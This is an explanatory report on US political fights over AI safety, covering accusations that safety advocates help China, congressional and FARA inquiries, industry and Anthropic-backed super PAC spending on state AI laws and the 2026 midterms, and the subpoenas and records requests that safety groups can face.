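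New York has started its own programme. In November Governor Kathy Hochul assigned it to a centre at Binghamton University, a public institution, with more than 80 scientists from across the state. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. The White House cannot control the programme, but its scientists work for a state and would have to respect the First Amendment if they advised companies on what a chatbot may say.

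Government secrecy also makes any future censorship charge harder to answer. In the autumn the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the government's testing scheme, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The misinformation researchers' records helped to clear them in court, but the public will have no such records to check if someone accuses federal testers of pressing a company to change its chatbot's political answers.

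## Why are AI safety advocates accused of helping China?

Opponents of AI regulation also accuse safety advocates of helping China. This charge is harder to answer than the one about censorship, because it can apply to people who never meant to help China. It often combines three accusations: that the rules advocates want would benefit China by accident, that foreigners pay for the advocacy, and that a foreign state directs it. The first is a serious objection to proposals for a long pause. The evidence of foreign money and direction mostly concerns socialist groups and opponents of data centres. In letters and subpoenas on foreign influence over AI, members of Congress have targeted one AI safety group, and they alleged British influence.

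### The argument

The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Leadership in AI is a matter of national security.
2. Safety rules slow American companies down.
3. China will not slow down.
4. People who campaign for the rules therefore serve China, whatever they intend.

*Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026), a commentary by the pseudonymous Amuse on X, makes the most careful version of the case. The writer argues that no particular activist need be taking Chinese money, because Beijing gains if American institutions reliably produce policies that suit it, even if nobody inside them knows. A group accused in this way has no defence, since it could have clean accounts, act in good faith and still be guilty. The essay then traces grants from Energy Foundation China, a climate charity with offices in Beijing, to American environmental groups, so readers are still likely to come away thinking about payments.

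Few people on either side dispute that AI matters to national security, but they disagree about how much a lead is worth. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, conceded in an interview that China would try to catch up if American companies stopped. But he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies already worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so China could steal whatever the companies gained by racing ahead. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian report on the interview, quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, who called the claim irresponsible. It could hurt innocent people, because researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States. But if Coxon is even partly right, a rule that forced companies to improve their security would protect the American lead.

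Whether safety rules slow companies down depends on the rule. As an invented example, suppose American companies are nine months ahead and China's progress doesn't depend on America's. A law that adds a month of testing before each release cuts the lead once, to eight months, provided the companies keep working on the next model while they test the current one. A rule that makes research 10 per cent slower reduces the lead by about 1.2 months every year and would eliminate it in seven and a half years. A nine-month pause would eliminate it at once. In reality, China's progress may partly depend on America's. American officials accuse Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and if they are right, a delayed release would delay China a little too. The critics are therefore right about a long unilateral pause, but they have a weak case against laws that mainly require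 companies to publish safety plans.

The evidence on whether China will slow down is mixed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes dismissive Chinese responses to Dario Amodei's call for slower development, which some people saw as a way to hold China back. It also describes a speech by Xi Jinping about controlling AI risks. It argues that the main obstacle to Chinese safety research is money. China has 539 billionaires, but a 2016 law puts charity under the Communist Party's leadership, so no Chinese equivalent of Coefficient Giving has emerged and the government has to lead the work.

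The Chinese government does regulate its AI companies. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, while American developers submit their models to CAISI voluntarily. But the Chinese rules are largely about political content, and Beijing also subsidises up to half the energy costs of AI data centres, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). China is unlikely to slow down on its own, though it may or may not accept a limit that also bound the United States.

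In April Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts to a panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complaining that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In September, during Xi's state visit, the Trump administration itself agreed with Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for discussing incidents. The next round of talks is scheduled for November. The two cases do differ, because American negotiators answer to the president, while one of Sanders's guests, Xue Lan, is a counsellor to China's State Council and was addressing an American audience at a senator's invitation. But an administration that holds such talks can't easily argue that discussing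 AI safety with Chinese officials is disloyal.

Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion would not follow. Slower American progress would be a drawback to weigh against whatever danger the rules prevent. If the danger is serious, an American system that escapes control would hurt Americans first. The critics have to assume the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about.

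Many safety advocates also support limits on exports of advanced chips to China, the policy that China's government most resents. Some of the Washington policy groups that Matsakis described in 2023 wanted tighter limits, and Amodei defended such controls in an essay in January 2025. The Bitcoin Policy Institute treats opposition to chip controls as Beijing's official line, so by its own measure these advocates are working against Beijing. The controls also partly answer the claim that China will not slow down, because they are a way to slow it without its consent.

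The accusation that AI safety advocates are helping China may not persuade many voters. The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after his survey mentioned the risk from China.

### Senator Cruz and the British centre

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. He argued it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or person to register and disclose their activities.

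Some of the facts supported Cruz. The centre had answered federal consultations on AI, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington. It collaborated on research with the British government's AI Safety Institute, and the two were about to co-host a conference in San Francisco. Cruz wrote that the centre's American branch was a shell with a "virtual office". FARA exempts scholarly work, but he pointed to Justice Department advice that political activity cancels the exemption. Americans have a legitimate interest in knowing when a foreign organisation is lobbying their government.

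The letter makes a weaker case about whose agent the centre was. Cruz called the centre itself a foreign principal, then asked for its registration as a foreign principal's agent. Joint research and a joint conference don't show that British officials gave it orders or paid for its lobbying. He also described AI "risks" as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, although the conference was about testing models and setting risk thresholds. He mentioned China only as the rival that would gain if America copied European rules. The centre said it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). Merrick Garland, the attorney general who received the request, left office two months later.

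### The Singham inquiries

Neville Roy Singham is an American who sold his technology company and lives in Shanghai. In 2023 the *New York Times* traced his money to groups whose output closely follows the Chinese government's positions. According to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), House Republicans say his network moved $278 million into American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous fund.

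The main inquiry concerns three nonprofits: The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (2026) says they repeatedly failed to hand over documents the committee first requested in 2025. The committee subpoenaed them in July 2026. In October it appeared to threaten to compel their staff to testify, according to a list of congressional investigations kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

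Much of this is legitimate oversight. The committee writes tax law, says it wants to know whether the rules for tax-exempt groups account for foreign control, and has asked for records of foreign contributions and of dealings with Singham. But its chairman, Jason Smith, has already stated his conclusion, calling the network "a machine with Shanghai Singham at the helm".

Singham is a US citizen, so his gifts alone do not prove that Beijing is paying. The Bitcoin Policy Institute reported that police in Delhi, in a case against an Indian news site in the network, had accused the Chinese government of being its "ultimate paymaster". A few weeks later, Senator Tom Cotton cited the institute in a letter to the Justice Department, but described this one police accusation as something "various investigations have found" (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He also acknowledged that nobody had charged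 any group in the network under FARA. A July letter from Representative Gooden's office (2026) cites a Fox News report that a grand jury had since begun to examine Singham's funding.

These groups have little to do with AI safety research. Tricontinental opposes American chip controls, and a sister outlet attacked Anthropic's Claude over its role in the war on Iran.

### Opposition to data centres

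China has tried to influence the American argument over data centres. In June OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, one of which produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. In August X found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, about 200 of which were posting about data centres. OpenAI, which needs data centres itself, did not claim that ordinary opposition was directed from abroad.

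Smith told NOTUS, in *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, that he "absolutely" believed foreign actors had sparked the opposition to AI data centres. Gallup found that roughly seven in ten Americans oppose having them nearby. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment* notes that 55 per cent of the politicians who have publicly opposed such projects are Republicans. Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, who wants the centres built, warned that "pretending AI anxiety is fake" was the surest way to fail.

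Most of the official requests rely on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which in May counted at least 54 local moratoriums on data centres. A follow-up report linked the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it calls the Singham network's political arm, to campaigns that contributed to ten. Even if every link is sound, most of the moratoriums remain unexplained. The institute also counts more than $2 billion given to American advocacy groups of many kinds by foreign-linked charities, chiefly Swiss and British. It cites a separate estimate of $39 million for twelve groups that oppose data centres, given mainly by Swiss, British and Danish donors. Neither figure is evidence of Chinese money.

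Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's report, used to be Bessent's adviser and chief speechwriter. In September, Smith and another committee chairman sent Bessent a letter that cited the institute's research and asked him to investigate. Lyman's old job doesn't make his findings wrong, but critics of AI safety groups treat connections like this as suspicious.

| Date | Request or inquiry | Target | AI safety group targeted |
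|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cruz to the Justice Department | Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes, over British links |
| 2025 to October 2026 | House Ways and Means Committee | Three nonprofits funded by Singham | None |
| 4 June 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Republicans to the FBI and White House science advisers | Campaigns against AI infrastructure | None |
| 10 June 2026 | Cotton to the Justice Department | Singham's network and foreign-funded groups | None |
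| 21 July 2026 | Six House members to the Justice Department | Groups active on AI infrastructure or chip controls | None |
| 10 September 2026 | House Science Committee to the groups themselves | Sierra Club, 350.org, Indivisible and Oil Change International | None |
| 22 September 2026 | Smith and the chairman of the House China committee to the Treasury and tax service | Tax-exempt groups opposing data centres | None |

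AI safety groups could still face these accusations. Cotton and the Bitcoin Policy Institute both cite Sanders's panel, which was about the field's central fear, as part of the foreign campaign. The July letter asks whether *any* organisation lobbying on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent, which would cover safety groups that want stricter controls on China. The complaint about Swiss and British billionaires would apply equally to the donor Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian. That accusation would have no connection to Beijing, but headlines would still include the word "foreign".

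### The Cold War inquiries into foundations

Dorgan (2026) reported in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* that BreakThrough News and The People's Forum have accused the Ways and Means Committee of McCarthyism. The closest precedent is a pair of House inquiries into whether tax-exempt foundations, including Ford and Rockefeller, were supporting subversion. The committee led by Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, largely cleared them after hearings in 1952. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, obtained a second inquiry, and its majority concluded in 1954 that foundations had promoted collectivist ideas. At one hearing, Wayne Hays, a Democratic member, read aloud several passages from papal encyclicals, and a committee researcher agreed that they resembled Communist writing before Hays revealed the source.

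The Bitcoin Policy Institute makes a similar inference when it treats Tricontinental's and Xue Lan's shared view of chip controls as a sign of coordination. The comparison is less fair to the Singham inquiry, which began with a documented flow of money from a donor living in China. Earlier Congresses also achieved more when they investigated money. Reece's report led to no major law, but Wright Patman's inquiries into foundations' finances in the 1960s helped produce a 1969 act that banned self-dealing and restricted lobbying by private foundations.

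### Nvidia

In November 2026 members of both parties accused Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of helping China. According to the Hindustan Times, three Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explain why his department had licensed exports of advanced chips. "National security must come before corporate sales targets," they wrote. Republicans on three congressional panels summoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a closed-door deposition about possible leaks and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and served Chinese firms. People briefed on intelligence allege that she worked for China's Ministry of State Security, and Nvidia's board and the FBI are investigating.

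The argument made against safety advocates applies more directly to Nvidia. A chip sold to a Chinese company adds to China's computing power, whereas a safety law in New York can help China only by slowing its competitors. Huang has openly opposed the ban on selling Nvidia's most powerful hardware to China, as have Tricontinental and Beijing. He argues that the ban pushes Chinese customers to build a rival chip industry. Economists and security experts can debate whether he is right without deciding that he works for Beijing.

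## Why does the AI industry spend money against AI safety laws?

AI companies lose little when a researcher publishes a warning about their systems, but they can lose a great deal if a legislator turns it into a bill that might delay a product or expose them to fines. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why such proposals attract organised opponents. If a rule protects millions of people a little and costs a few companies a lot, each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any of the millions will do more than vote. AI safety advocates began to face this kind of opposition in 2024, over a California bill. By November 2026 investors and executives who wanted lighter rules had spent more than $50 million on elections. Unusually, a rival network that Anthropic helps to fund said it had spent even more on candidates who wanted stricter rules.

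### What the state bills required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the California bill, SB 1047, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor it. The bill applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold that later bills reused.

Opponents of Wiener's bill had a good argument about open models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers can't control what strangers do with a copy, so fear of being sued after a disaster might lead companies to stop releasing these models, which many academics and start-ups rely on. Wiener narrowed the bill, and Anthropic gave the amended version tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it over concerns that it was too broad and would stifle innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

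| Bill | What developers had to do | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits; the state could sue over catastrophic harm | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, some Democrats in Congress | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers; fines up to $1 million | Technology trade groups | Newsom signed it |
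| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines up to $3 million | Investors and trade groups | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version, which takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers could sue | The White House | Died in the state senate |

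SB 53, which Wiener introduced the year after the veto, dropped the audits and the lawsuits over disasters. The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but Hochul insisted on removing that clause. Both laws now mostly require the largest companies to disclose information.

Opponents kept fighting anyway. A company might reasonably fear that fifty states would each add duties to a disclosure law, or that a court could punish it for breaking its published safety plan. The Trump administration also objected to the Utah bill, written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill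 had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Most opponents of state laws within the AI industry say they want a federal law instead. Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The case for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is strongest for ordinary businesses. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes its chief executive, Matt Schruers, on state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so. A small company may leave a state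 with such rules. The association's claim that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker, because most of that sum is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

The small-business argument doesn't fit the safety laws well. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Fiefia's bill cover only developers of the largest models and put the heaviest duties on companies with revenue of $500 million or more. Their requirements are also similar enough that a company could use much of the same paperwork in each state.

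Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, before any court had ruled, with one that mainly requires notices. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes important safety and testing requirements.

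In June 2026 House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. By then Trahan had announced that she would rewrite the bill that followed the draft to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

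Other industries have also preferred to lobby one government instead of many. Cigarette makers lobbied for weak state laws that overrode cities' smoking bans. After Morton Grove, a town in Illinois, banned handguns in 1981, the NRA campaigned for state laws to stop towns from making their own gun rules, and more than forty states now have such a law.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light federal rules, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

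The network has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission, so it can reward friends and punish opponents in both parties. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, says the founders explicitly copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and share a strategist with it.

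Public First was founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party and a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the other side's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

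Anthropic has said that the nonprofit may not spend Anthropic's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This condition limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to Public First. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google and X have donated as well, but outsiders cannot check this.

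The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, and their biggest difference is over pre-emption, according to a CNBC report posted on Rep. Lieu's office website. Their advertisements do not always mention AI, and voters who saw either of two Texas examples could not easily have learned what the funders wanted. Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", with one reference to technology investment that would help "defeat China" (Texas Tribune (2026)). A super PAC with ties to Anthropic praised another candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, for being "strong on border security", according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *The AI candidates for Congress*.

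### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. The seat was safely Democratic and the incumbent was retiring, so the June primary would decide the race. Leading the Future made him its first target.

One early advertisement attacked Bores's record on AI regulation, NOTUS reported. Others attacked him from the left over his years as an engineer at Palantir, whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. Bores said he had quit over Palantir's work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir, so the network's donors were probably not much troubled by Palantir's government contracts.

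By February the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million, and pro-safety groups had spent about $19 million, including about $15 million from Public First in support of Bores.

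Leading the Future had opposed Bores, the best-known author of the RAISE Act, and he lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

The money may not have decided the result. Rogelberg notes that people expected Lasher to win anyway, and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, which "elevated" him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act, and he doesn't mention the $19 million spent to help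 Bores. The attacks did bring Bores national attention, but nobody can separate their effect from the effect of that spending.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly trying to send "a signal to other politicians". A legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to regulate AI. The spending could have this effect even if the advertisements changed no votes, and election results would not show it. But in the same month Fiefia won easily in Utah after criticising AI super PACs, so the signal was at least mixed.

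Leading the Future opposed a politician because of a law he had written, as any interest group may do. Its advertisements did not try to defund or punish the scientists whose work informed the law, so the campaign was not a targeted backlash against research. The spending still matters to those scientists because it shows how much some companies will pay to stop proposals based on their findings.

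### What happened in November

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Leading the Future and Public First both claimed success. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit found that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported had won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent).

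The comparison is misleading because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, often behind candidates with little record on AI. A group with no influence that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning, and 8 who each had an even chance, would average 42 winners out of 48, one more than Leading the Future had.

Fairshake's results show the same pattern. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White argues that super PACs back near-certain winners partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their win rates. Backing a safe candidate may also bring a network something more useful, since the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped.

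Leading the Future's allies did badly when they took risks. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, the network spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Buckhout lost the general election, in which an advertisement attacked her for having AI super PAC support (Tech Oversight, 2026, *The AI Election*) and a newer pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, spent $612,000 against her.

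Two of the winners Public First supported, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Wiener, had written state AI laws. But both were Democrats in an election that went heavily to the Democrats, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost. That national swing also makes it hard to attribute Graham's defeat to AI money. A fair test would compare similar candidates with and without the money, but the networks choose candidates for reasons that also affect who wins.

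Donors cannot rely on the candidates they help elect either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

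But the industry needs much less from Congress than safety advocates do. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them, and Trump could still veto the bill. The network can therefore lose most close races and still get the result it wants, although without a federal law the states would remain free to pass their own.

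### Why the totals differ

News organisations published very different totals for the two networks' spending, mostly because they were counting different things.

Bloomberg's figures are the largest, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, a number Public First supplied itself. Sledge, in The Intercept, counted both networks' spending on the primaries. TechCrunch's figure, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, covers only Leading the Future's primary spending. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, and Newsweek counted only pro-industry groups' direct spending on candidates (Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*).

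| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | At least $117 million | Both networks, the whole midterm campaign |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | $79 million | All AI super PACs, House and Senate seats |
| The Intercept, in Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |
| Newsweek, in Financial Express | More than $29 million | Pro-industry groups, direct spending on candidates |
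| TechCrunch, in UA.News | $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries only |

The Intercept's and TechCrunch's numbers are consistent if Public First spent about $23 million in the primaries. Leading the Future spent roughly another $10 million in the general election, bringing its total for federal candidates to about $37 million, well below Bloomberg's $54 million. State races such as Florida's account for some of the difference, and advertising by the network's nonprofit may account for more. Public First's own figure exceeds its spending on federal candidates by even more, probably because it includes issue advertising and gifts to allied groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Wiener. The $79 million is therefore the best estimate of what AI groups spent to influence congressional elections, while the $117 million is closer to the two networks' whole political budget.

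Some of Leading the Future's money is hard to trace. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### An industry on both sides

Earlier industries also used elections to warn politicians. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax in 2009 and lost his primary by a wide margin the next year. Climate campaigners still cite him as the reason Republicans avoid the subject, although he had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout. The NRA can do more than pay for advertisements because millions of its members choose candidates based on gun policy. AI companies have far more users than the NRA has members, but they have no comparable group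 of loyal voters, which may be why they run advertisements about the border.

Anthropic and its staff have financed a campaign network to elect allies of the company's regulators, which no large oil company or gun maker did. The nearest precedent is Philip Morris's support for the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Smaller rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from Philip Morris, the market leader.

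David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same complaint about Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture normally means that an industry comes to control the agency that should restrain it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

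The economics behind the charge are sound. If complying with a safety law cost every company $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would lose 4 per cent of it, and one with $50 billion would lose 0.04 per cent. Anthropic did support SB 53, and Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted laws of this kind. An established company can sincerely believe that its product is dangerous and still benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

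Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard and would gain nothing by harming start-ups, which are among its most important customers. The exemption is his best argument, because the law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and on rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can all afford them. The law would therefore be a poor way to shut out competitors unless a future legislature lowered the threshold.

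Sacks's inference about motive is weaker. The investors behind Leading the Future own stakes in companies that would benefit from light rules, so the same reasoning would discredit his side too. People can work out whom a rule binds and whom it keeps out without knowing why anyone supports it.

Anthropic's money still lets opponents describe independent findings about dangerous AI as part of the company's campaign against its competitors, even when the researchers have never taken any of that money. Nobody could plausibly have described research on smoking that way. Public First makes the accusation easier by keeping most of its nonprofit's donors secret, which the law allows but does not require.

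## What can subpoenas, records requests and leaked emails do to AI safety groups?

Some opponents of AI safety groups can force those groups to hand over documents. In August 2025 OpenAI used its litigation with Elon Musk to demand private messages from several small nonprofits. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, included METR in an investigation of AI companies.

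### Who can demand documents

| Instrument | Who can use it | Who has to answer | Main limits | Risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | A House or Senate committee | Almost anyone in the United States | The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate | Up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, if the Justice Department prosecutes |
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC, other agencies and state attorneys general | Anyone who may hold evidence | It must fit a law that the office enforces | A court order, then fines for contempt |
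| Discovery subpoena | A lawyer for either side in a lawsuit | Anyone who may hold evidence, including outsiders | Relevance, cost and legal privileges | A court order, then fines for contempt |
| Records request | Anyone | Public bodies only | Exemptions for privacy, secrets and some internal drafts | A lawsuit, and often the requester's legal fees |

A letter from a member of Congress is only a request. A committee needs a subpoena to compel an answer, and most House chairs can issue one without a vote. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying House subpoenas.

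A group usually can't get a judge to block a congressional subpoena. In 1970 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the bank records of the United States Servicemen's Fund, a nonprofit that opposed the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, so the fund could not stop the subpoena. The fund also couldn't refuse to comply and defend itself at a contempt trial, because the subpoena had gone to its bank. A committee that wanted the names of an AI safety group's donors could likewise subpoena the group's bank.

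State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws and supervise charities, so nearly every American nonprofit answers to at least one of them. Their demands can be very detailed. In its August 2026 subpoena to OpenAI, the office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "identify" to mean, for a meeting, giving its date, time, place, medium and attendees. A nonprofit would need weeks to do this for every call with a legislator's staff.

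The courts offer more protection from attorneys general and agencies than from Congress. In 1958 the Supreme Court overturned a $100,000 contempt fine that Alabama had won against the NAACP for withholding its membership lists. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made all charities report their main donors to the attorney general. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on Musk's X. She found that the FTC had probably acted in retaliation. The agency appealed. But a group that claims retaliation has to prove it and pay for the case. The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months, largely because of lawsuits by X.

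In a private lawsuit, each side can collect evidence from the other and from outsiders through a process called discovery. To demand documents from an outsider, a lawyer signs a subpoena, which no judge checks beforehand. The outsider normally has two weeks to object in writing. If it does, the side that wants the documents must ask a judge to enforce the demand. Objecting therefore costs little and often ends the matter, but a group that ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court.

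Most of the cost of complying is lawyers' time. Suppose a small nonprofit has 60,000 emails and chat messages, and its lawyer charges $150 an hour and can check 50 messages an hour. Checking them all would take 1,200 hours and cost $180,000. If the demand covered only the 500 messages that mention one person, the cost would fall to $1,500. The breadth of a demand can therefore matter more to a small group than whether the group has anything to hide.

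### Records requests

METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so they can ignore a records request. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI belongs to a state university, the American testing centre is part of a federal agency, and UK AISI is part of a British government department, so all three have to respond. Whether the law applies depends mainly on who employs the researcher, so a grant from Coefficient Giving would not exempt a Berkeley professor.

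Public bodies can withhold some records. US federal agencies can refuse to release classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and a British government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer. US state laws vary in how much they protect unfinished research.

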